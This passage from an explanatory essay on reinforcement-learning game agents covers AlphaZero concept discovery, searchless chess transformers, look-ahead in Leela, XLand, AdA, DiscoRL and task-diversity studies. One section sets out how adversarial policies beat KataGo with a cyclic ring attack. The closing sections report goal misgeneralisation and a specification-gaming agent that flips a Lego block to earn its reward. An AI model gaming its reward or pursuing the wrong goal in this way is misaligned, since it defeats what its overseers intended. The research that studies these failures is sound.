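Here $z_t$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The method favours vectors that use few activations. The result is an unnamed candidate concept, and other positions whose best lines meet the same conditions serve as examples of it.

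Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples. Schut and colleagues trained the student to imitate the final version on some examples and tested it on the rest. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved its play much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

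The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and recorded the activations. They kept a concept only if patterns in the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 would have passed both filters.

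Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then took a three-stage test. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without explanations or labels. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing examples | After seeing examples |
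|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to attack, and Black advanced a pawn to drive it back to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, which justified a detour that looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. Without the weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster found the combination useful but "not natural".

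All four players improved, but this is weak evidence that they learned these specific concepts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant. A cruder check is less convincing, because if rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would still rise about 5% of the time.

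The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions between the two tests. The players may simply have noticed that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. They had compared concept examples with random positions when teaching the AI student, and the same comparison with people would have helped to test this explanation. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

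A further complication is that one of the players, Kramnik, had already analysed AlphaZero's games for DeepMind. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists him alongside D. Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. It is also doubtful how new the concepts were. The filter shows that they were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but the grandmasters found a quarter of the moves before any teaching.

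### Strong chess without search

Researchers at Google DeepMind also tested how well a network can play without any search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, equivalent to about 24 years of computation on one machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates, without any reward or self-play.

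To choose a move, the transformer estimates the value of each legal move in turn and plays the best one. This takes one pass per move, or about 30 for a typical position, but the program never examines the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other programs, with and without search:

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
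| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. To solve a puzzle, it had to find every move of the winning line. Memorization can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data. But in complete games, the transformer was 171 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero with search and more than 400 points weaker than Stockfish.

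In blitz games on Lichess, the transformer was rated 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, people, unlike programs, resign lost positions, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The rating was also achieved with some help from search. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves have almost the same estimated value, and the transformer could keep switching plans without finishing the game. Judging each position by itself can evidently gain a winning advantage, but it isn't always enough to win from there. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them had an estimated chance of winning above 99%.

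Other networks have become even stronger at playing without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a network that recognises some fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. In one example, it finds the only move that draws and correctly judges the position as drawn. A program that relies on calculation can struggle with fortresses because, even after searching many moves ahead, it may find only that the stronger side still has its extra pieces.

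### Signs of look-ahead within one pass

These networks learn to predict the results of a search, so their judgements are in some sense compressed calculation. That doesn't mean they calculate when they play. A network might have learned which patterns usually go with which results, which would be recognition in Simon's sense, or its layers might themselves work through some of the coming moves.

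AlphaZero's code isn't public, so researchers outside DeepMind usually study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same training method. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela's policy network without its search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has stored about a particular square.

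The researchers used puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White puts a knight where a pawn must capture it, and the capture allows a rook to give checkmate. The knight's move is the first, the pawn's the second and the rook's the third, if each player's turn counts as one move. If the network looks ahead, it should have some information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They changed a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both positions, then reran it on the original with one square's activations replaced by those from the altered position. If the network then gives the right move a much lower probability, the square's original activations held information the network used to find that move.

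The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most important unrelated square had a smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking only this connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

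This is stronger evidence than McGrath and colleagues could get from probes alone, because blocking the information changed the network's choice. But it comes from a selected set of positions. Of 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How it does so varies considerably from position to position.

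### When habit overrules calculation

Even when the network finds the right move, it doesn't always play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, including many with a forced checkmate, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output gave a different one. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

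Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, so the network had evidently worked out at least part of the solution. In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Such caution is usually sensible, since giving away pieces loses most games. In its later layers, the network gave more weight to safety and less to attack. When the researchers shifted its activations to counter these preferences, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

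This supports the explanation that a learned habit had overridden the calculation, but doesn't prove it in every case. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, so anything that made the network more aggressive would have helped it find them. A second result is harder to explain by aggression alone. The same network also predicts who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move it chose. Comparing the positions after the two moves would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes, which helps explain why even a short search adds so much strength.

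The cautious late layers also make the network stronger. Its rating is 2,268 with all 15 layers, but would be 1,117 if it stopped after the twelfth. So the caution that spoils some brilliant moves probably prevents far more blunders.

A single pass through the network therefore seems to combine recognition with some calculation. Simon's account of intuition covers only the recognition, since recognising a familiar cue doesn't involve working out what the opponent will do next. The calculation is more limited than a search. The number of layers is fixed, so the network can't spend more computation on a difficult position, and it can't play out a line and check the result. Its judgements still count as learned intuition because it makes them without a separate search.

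### Opponents that beat KataGo

The forgotten puzzles are mistakes on individual moves, which search can often correct. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) reports a weakness that search does not reliably correct in KataGo, an open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to defeat KataGo. These adversaries win by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges, not by playing better Go.

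The most successful method is the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The capture can decide the game because the ring contains so many stones. KataGo could save the ring by responding in time, but it treats the ring as safe until it can no longer prevent the capture.

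Searching longer doesn't remove the problem. The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to 10 million simulations per move, more than 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in its self-play games. Silver and colleagues had suggested that AlphaZero's search works well with a neural network because averaging many evaluations cancels out the network's errors. That works when the errors are roughly independent. But if the network overrates the ring in every position where it appears, the average is wrong too, and the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring.

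Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the attack and, playing without computer help, convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs. Because the attack transferred between separately trained networks, the weakness is more likely to come from something the programs share, such as their training method or network design, than from an accident of one training run. This also makes the attack relevant to DeepMind's programs, although these tests did not include AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero.

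KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested whether this had worked by training the earlier adversary further against the improved program:

| KataGo version | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after training on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |

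These win rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the extra training made the attack harder. The second adversary faced a much deeper search, so its 56% is more impressive than it looks next to the first result. It won by making a larger, oblong ring. The new attacks also used different shapes inside the ring, but these make little difference to the best play, and a human player could easily handle all of them.

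### Which judgements to trust

Go easily meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, a regular environment. The cyclic attack shows how a program can still fail the second, an adequate opportunity to learn. In self-play, a program trains only on the positions that it and its copies tend to produce. If both sides share a blind spot and neither tries to capture a large ring, the network gets little feedback about whether such rings are safe, even after millions of games.

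The rule of capture is the same for a ring of stones as for any other group, so a beginner who has never seen a particular ring can still count the empty points next to it and see how close it is to being captured. KataGo's search applies that rule exactly whenever it reaches a capture. But the network's ability to judge which groups are safe does not extend to unfamiliar shapes, much as DQN's skill at Freeway did not carry over to heavier traffic.

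The network's estimates are therefore most reliable in positions like those common in its training games. Results against ordinary opponents are a good guide to performance there, since such opponents mostly lead the game into similar positions. They are a much weaker guide to performance against an opponent who has studied the program and is looking for its mistakes. Adding those mistakes to the training data helps with the shapes people have already found, but the oblong ring beat KataGo after its developer had added examples of earlier shapes.

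## XLand, AdA and DiscoRL: training on many tasks to handle new ones

KataGo's weakness suggests that a program can play millions of games and still have too narrow an experience. From 2021, researchers at DeepMind tried to widen their agents' experience by training them on millions of computer-generated tasks, then testing them on tasks they had never practised. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives AlphaZero as an example of the limitation the researchers wanted to overcome, because AlphaZero had to train from scratch for every new game.

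### How XLand generates a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which players have a first-person view, move around and carry objects. Each task combines a world, a game and a set of other players.

A program makes each world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps of different heights. A world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. The program then places the players and the objects, which are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player gets one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started.

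A game gives each player a goal, built from simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". A goal can offer several options, each with several conditions, and the reward at each step is:

$$r = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only when every condition of an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. If the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent", the player earns 1 on every step when it satisfies either option. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so a player can score at most 900.

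Hide and seek needs only two short goals. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen by the opponent. With about 200 basic relations and up to three options of three conditions each, the same system can express more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

The agent receives its goal as an input, along with the picture. This partly answers Lake's complaint that DQN would have to train again for every new goal. In 500 simple tasks, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, and the agent did almost as well as when they also reset its memory. However, the agent can take only goals that XLand's relations can express.

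### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are of little use for training, because the agent either solves them easily or never scores at all. The training program therefore tries out each proposed task first. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a control player that chooses its actions at random. With one set of thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, the program accepts a task only if the random player averages less than 5 points, the agent beats it by at least 2 points in all ten attempts, and the agent never scores above 450. Some invented scores show the effect:

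| Proposed task | Random player | Agent's ten attempts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand near a sphere that is already close | 310 | 820 to 890 | Reject, too easy |
| Fetch a cube from the top of a ramp | 1 | 15 to 280 | Train |
| Bring together two objects hidden on different floors | 0 | 0 | Reject, too hard |

The third task may be solvable, but the agent can't learn from a reward it never reaches, which was DQN's problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Similar tasks can pass the filter once the agent has improved.

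The best thresholds also change during training. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent did better than another across a range of validation tasks, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

They repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one (distillation) and later trained in games where that agent was one of the other players. To encourage exploration, agents in the first two generations earned a point for making their goal true, then another for making it false again, and so on. Later generations used the ordinary reward.

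Selecting tasks made a large difference. Stooke and colleagues measured the score that an agent reached or exceeded on 90% of the test games. That score fell by about 65% when they left out task selection and by about 20% when they left out only the copying and altering of agents.

According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At normal speed, that much play would take about 845 years.

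### Results on tasks kept out of training

The main test had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of a game and a world with seven choices of fellow player each. The final agent scored in 95% of them without practicing on these tasks. The rest were impossible even for a person, for example because the agent had to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the agent needed only one rewarded step out of 900 to score in a task. Its median score was 112%, where 100% is roughly the best that a reference group of trained agents could achieve. This scale doesn't show how the agent compares with people or with perfect play.

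None of the test games had appeared in training, but they used the same kinds of objects, relations, controls and physics. For instance, the agent had never played hide and seek, but it had often had the goal of seeing another player while that player pursued a different goal. Playing hide and seek still counts as zero-shot transfer, because it combined familiar goals in a new way and the agent could not have memorised how to play it. This is evidence that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle games with different controls or physics.

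Some of the 42 hand-designed tasks differed more from the training tasks. In one, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a layout the world generator never allowed in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind admits that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently.

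In another hand-made task, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both of the others, but those two were apart. It moved them around for about 50 seconds, then stopped when the arrangement was right. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it had to recognise from the picture that it had reached the goal. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's activations whether the goal was met, with at least 80% accuracy. The agent seems to have found the solution by trial and error, but it had evidently learned to recognise success, which counts as learned intuition.

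### Fine-tuning and failures

The researchers also fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-made tasks, giving it 100 million steps of practice on each, which took about 30 minutes. An untrained agent given the same amount of practice reached at least 9% of the best possible score on average. The XLand agent scored 39% before practising and 77% afterwards.

This comparison rightly gives both agents equal practice on the new task, and the XLand agent does much better. But the practice was short, so the experiment can't show whether the untrained agent would have caught up with more of it. The XLand agent also started with about 2,000 times as much experience from other tasks. DeepMind claimed in its announcement that agents starting from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all", but Stooke and colleagues report only that they failed at most of them.

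When the agent failed at tasks it had not practised, the failures often reflected what was missing from its training. In some tasks, it had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. It had never trained in a world with a place it could not escape from, so it had never had a reason to be careful. It also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row.

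Another task required the agent to lead a second player onto a certain floor. The second player would follow the agent, but the agent couldn't see that player's goal and didn't experiment to find out how the player would react. With 30 minutes of fine-tuning, the agent learned to lead the player there in an easier version of the task.

### AdA: learning from one attempt to the next

In the original XLand, touching or moving an object had the same kind of effect in every task, so an agent could learn these effects once and rely on them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added production rules. With such a rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both disappear when they come near each other, and a purple cube appear. The rules differ between tasks, and the program can hide some or all of them from the agent. The agent can't know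 from earlier training which hidden rules apply in a new task, so it has to experiment.

The agent, called AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), plays the same task several times in a row. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets. A training episode consists of one to six trials. AdA keeps its memory from one trial to the next and loses it only when the episode ends. Unlike the earlier XLand agent, AdA receives its latest reward as an input, so it can remember which actions succeeded.

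AdA learns on two very different timescales. During training, reinforcement learning changed its weights over 100 billion steps, or more than 420 years of play at normal speed. A network earns more reward if it explores in the early trials and later uses what it found, so training favoured weights that produce this behaviour. In the tests, the weights stayed fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next came from what AdA had stored in its memory, an example of in-context adaptation.

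A held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears shows how this works. AdA has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One of two hidden rules turns the right combination of objects into a black cube, while the other destroys objects that AdA needs to make it. The world has drops that AdA can't climb back up, and AdA can see only part of the world at a time.

When AdA has only one or two trials, it tries different combinations and either finds the cube or gets stuck. Getting stuck ruins that trial, but the objects return for the next one, and AdA can remember which combination to avoid. Once AdA finds the right combination, it repeats it in later trials and collects the objects more efficiently. When AdA has eight trials, its score in the last one is close to that of a version whose weights the researchers fine-tuned.

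AdA scored higher with extra trials than with one on more than 80% of the held-out tasks that the program had generated. In a single trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse.

### AdA compared with people

Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to human players. Both the players and AdA improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly, especially over the first few. The players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for such differences, the researchers also measured AdA and the players against the best scores each had achieved, and both again improved with practice.

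These results support the claim that AdA adapts to a new XLand task about as fast as a person. They don't show that it learns as fast in general, because AdA had already spent centuries of simulated time in XLand. The human players had a lifetime of experience outside XLand, and some tasks reveal the difference. People could solve Spacer Tool, a task that requires using one object to move another, but AdA could not, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better in a task that apparently demanded very precise control.

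AdA's adaptation is also temporary. At the end of an episode, it loses everything it has discovered about the task and would have to rediscover it if it met the same task later. A version trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes.

### What made adaptation possible

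AdA performed better when it could look back at specific earlier moments. It uses a transformer, which can draw on any stored moment when choosing an action. A standard recurrent network, which has to compress the past into one running summary, did much worse. Giving the recurrent network a way to look back at stored moments made up most of the difference.

As in the first XLand study, the choice of training tasks was important. The most successful method kept an archive of tasks where AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. It estimated this shortfall from the last trial, so it selected tasks that were still difficult after AdA had had a chance to adapt. A new task replaced the archived task with the smallest shortfall if the new task's shortfall was larger. Agents trained this way adapted much better than those trained on tasks chosen at random, and the archived tasks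 became more complex as training went on.

Distillation made it possible to train larger networks. A network whose transformer had 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch for 22 billion steps. When both also imitated a small teacher for the first 4 billion steps, the larger network did clearly better. Bauer and colleagues suspect that agents starting from scratch learn poor internal representations early on and struggle to unlearn them.

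They also tested whether more varied training tasks help, by comparing a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. Both sizes of network they tested adapted better after training on the larger pool, and the larger network gained more. The set-up was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the extra tasks caused the improvement. But each comparison used only one training run. The larger pool also had both more worlds and more games, so it isn't clear which mattered.

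### DiscoRL: learning the learning rule

AdA could learn from its own trials, but people had written the rule that changed its weights during training. Researchers usually develop such rules, such as Q-learning, through long trial and error. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a way to learn one automatically from the experience of many agents.

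The result, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. Normally, people write the formula for the error that an agent's training reduces, such as the squared difference between DQN's Q-value and its target. In DiscoRL, the meta-network computes the error from the agent's predictions and the rewards it received. The agent also makes some predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the meta-network can learn how to use them.

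The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its updates do nothing useful. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, use it to update their weights. A program then measures how well the agents perform and calculates how changing the meta-network would have improved their performance. It adjusts the meta-network accordingly, and the cycle repeats. Once the rule is finished, the researchers use it to train new agents.

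The first version, Disco57, learned from agents playing the 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then tested it on two sets of environments that weren't used to discover it: ProcGen, a group of arcade-style games with generated levels, and the 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that IMPALA had learned. For a second version, Disco103, they added both sets to the discovery process. They tested both versions on three further games: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon exploration game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms, and the rule performed better as the number of discovery environments grew. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it.

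Oh and colleagues call the tests on ProcGen and DeepMind Lab "zero-shot" because they did not adjust the learning rule for the new environments. The agents still had to learn each environment through practice. An agent that learns NetHack with DiscoRL has no knowledge of Atari, so only the method of learning transfers. DQN's designers had done something similar by hand when they tuned its settings on a few games and reused them for the rest. DiscoRL automates much more of this work, although people still chose the discovery environments and designed the networks.

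The three systems bring different things to a new task:

| System | Already learned | What changes during the new task |
|---|---|---|
| XLand agent without fine-tuning | A policy | Short-term memory of the current attempt |
| AdA | A policy that explores and adapts | Memory that lasts for several attempts |
| DiscoRL | A rule for updating weights | The weights of a new agent |

### Testing variety as the cause

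DiscoRL improved as its discovery environments became more numerous, diverse and complex, and as the amount of experience grew, so the effects of these factors are hard to separate. In XLand, too, a new task can differ from the old ones in many ways at once. Seth, Shah and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Washington built an environment called Banyan to vary one kind of diversity at a time (*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, 2026). They also tested what happens when the agent keeps updating its weights from one set of tasks to the next.

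In Banyan, an agent moves around a grid and makes a goal object by transforming and combining other objects. Each task has three parts that the researchers can vary separately:

- the layout of the walls and objects
- the identities of the objects
- the topology, which is the shape of the recipe for making the goal object

For example, a recipe might require the agent to transform one object and then combine the result with another. Changing the objects keeps this order, but changing the topology might require combining two objects first and then transforming the result. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal object, but not the recipe. It earns a reward of 1 for making the goal object and −1 for using up a necessary object in the wrong combination. Unlike AdA's hidden rules, the effects of combining or transforming particular objects are the same in every task, so an agent can store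 them in its weights.

An agent first trains on one set of tasks, $d_1$, and then on a set of new ones, $d_2$. Seth and colleagues measure how much its success rate changes at the switch:

$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$$

The transfer gap is an agent's success rate when it starts the new task set $d_2$ minus its success rate when it finishes the earlier set $d_1$. If an agent finishes $d_1$ at 0.80 and starts $d_2$ at 0.30, the gap is −0.50. A gap of zero means the success rate doesn't drop on the new tasks. On its own, this isn't evidence of skill, because an agent that solves only 10% of the tasks in each set also has a gap of zero.

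The gap shrank towards zero as the researchers increased the number of layouts, object assignments or topologies in $d_1$. This happened both with PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy directly, and with PQN, a form of Q-learning. PQN's value estimates also had smaller errors on the first new tasks, so the agent's ability to predict future reward had transferred as well as its behaviour. The researchers changed only one kind of diversity at a time, so these results are stronger evidence than the XLand studies that variety itself causes transfer.

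Variety also helped in a second environment, where an agent moves objects by bumping into them. The gap shrank from about −0.95 after training on one object assignment to about −0.5 after training on 1,000, but the agent still did much worse at first on the new tasks.

The researchers also measured backward transfer, the change in an agent's success on old tasks after it trains on new ones. A negative value indicates forgetting. In Banyan, training on more topologies clearly improved backward transfer, while more layouts or object assignments had no visible effect. Seth and colleagues point out that an agent can reuse the same order of steps when only the layout or objects change, but each topology requires its own order. Training on many topologies therefore requires the agent to learn more about how recipes work.

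### When variety slows later learning

The result was different when PPO agents trained on ten sets of tasks in a row. Seth and colleagues varied the number of layouts and topologies together, from one of each to 256 of each. The second column below gives results for sets with 16 layouts and 16 topologies, and the third for sets with 256 of each:

| Success rate | 16 of each | 256 of each |
|---|---|---|
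| At the end of the first set | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| At the end of the tenth set | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The agents with 256 of each performed almost as well when the tasks changed, but then improved very little. Agents with less variety started lower but finished well ahead. Beyond 16 of each, every increase in variety reduced the final success rate.

Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the learning curve. An agent's success rate at the end of the tenth set equals its rate at the end of the first, plus the nine transfer gaps and the improvement it made while training on the later sets. Variety helps by bringing the gaps close to zero, but if the agent also stops improving within each set, its success rate barely changes from one set to the next. With 256 of each, the total change over nine switches was 0.04, compared with 0.25 with 16 of each.

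The agents trained with the most variety still learned something from the later sets. After they had trained on all ten, their success rate on the first set had risen from 0.77 to 0.93, although they had not practised those tasks in the meantime. Seth and colleagues conclude that later training improved skills common to all the sets, but not knowledge specific to each new one. If the agents had learned only common skills, they should have done about as well on the tenth set as on the first. Their higher score on the first suggests that they also kept specific knowledge from early training. Seth and colleagues suspect that the features a network learns first shape what it can learn later, a problem known as primacy bias.

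Part of the effect may simply come from having more combinations to practice. With 256 layouts and 256 topologies, there are 65,536 combinations, 256 times as many as with 16 of each. If training on each set lasts equally long, the agent practices each combination far less and has less chance to learn its details. This would help explain the slow progress on new tasks, but not why performance on the first set improved so much without further practice.

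Larger networks, a transformer memory, continued practice on earlier tasks and a method meant to keep the network able to learn all failed to restore learning at high variety. Giving each set its own output layer made success fall to about 0.1 at every switch and removed the benefit to earlier tasks. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, an environment with simulated physics and much less orderly tasks. Seth and colleagues tested the remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work, and they mostly used only three training runs for each. They also point out that much larger networks might behave differently.

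The result doesn't contradict the success of XLand or AdA. Their main tests measured how well agents with fixed weights handled new tasks, which is closer to the Banyan measurements that showed small transfer gaps. Fine-tuning did change the XLand agent's weights, but each test involved practice on only one new task, so these tests don't show whether the agent could have learned a long series of new tasks.

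## When the skill transfers and the goal does not

The XLand agent failed some new tasks because it lacked a skill, such as building several ramps in a row. An agent can also fail when its skills work, because it uses them for something other than what its reward measured. DeepMind came across a clear case by accident in an agent that had learned to follow a guide.

### An agent that learns by following

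Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres repeatedly in an order that it isn't told and that changes each episode. It earns 1 point for its first sphere and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 point for a wrong one. After a mistake, it continues as if the wrong sphere were its first. The reverse order also counts as correct. With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order is right one time in 12.

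The agent could find the order by trial and error, but in training it could often follow a guide instead, which was easier. The guide was a hand-programmed bot that visited the spheres in the correct order in the same landscape. It came and went during an episode, so the agent benefited from remembering the route as well as following. The agent received no reward for following itself, but its network also had to learn to predict the guide's position, which made it attend to the guide. Without this extra training target, the agent scored nothing.

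Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from the guide:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

CT stands for cultural transmission, and $E$ is the guide's score. The three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the guide present throughout, present for only the first half, and absent throughout. Suppose the guide scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores about 20, 10 and 0, so CT is 0.75. An agent that remembers the route after the guide leaves scores 20, 20 and 0, so CT is 1. An agent that can find the order by itself scores 20 every time, so CT is 0.

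In a small, empty world, the agent learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to experiment until it found the right order of spheres without help. To train their best agent, the researchers used a program that made the tasks harder when CT rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that even a simpler program, which changed only the size of the world, kept the agent from reaching the experimenting stage. The agent earned reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, but the choice of tasks kept it dependent on its guide.

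The final agent followed very faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every circuit it completed went in the direction the guide had shown.

### A guide that goes the wrong way

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the guide with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points. Under the scoring rules, ten correct visits earn 10 points, while a first visit followed by nine wrong ones earns 1 − 9 = −8. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1. The trained agent did far worse because it was good at following the bot.

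The sphere-following agent could have noticed the problem, because its past reward is one of its inputs. AdA learned to use the same input because doing so helped in its training tasks. The sphere-following agent had trained only with near-perfect guides, so it had little chance to learn that a penalty could mean the guide was wrong.

When a guide showed a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. In another test, the guide showed the correct route for 900 steps and then began making mistakes, but the agent kept following it. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of guides, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns when to copy a guide and when to explore.

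### Three ways to fail

Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when an agent is capable of the intended task in a new situation but competently does something else that would also have scored well in training. They count an agent as capable if a little further tuning would let it do the task well.

The same agent also lost its skill when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. DQN lost its skill in a similar way in altered Atari games.

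Specification gaming is different because the fault lies in the reward. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to a reply to a reader of *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, the agent received a fixed bonus for grasping the red block while the block's bottom face was more than 3 cm up. The agent flipped the block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

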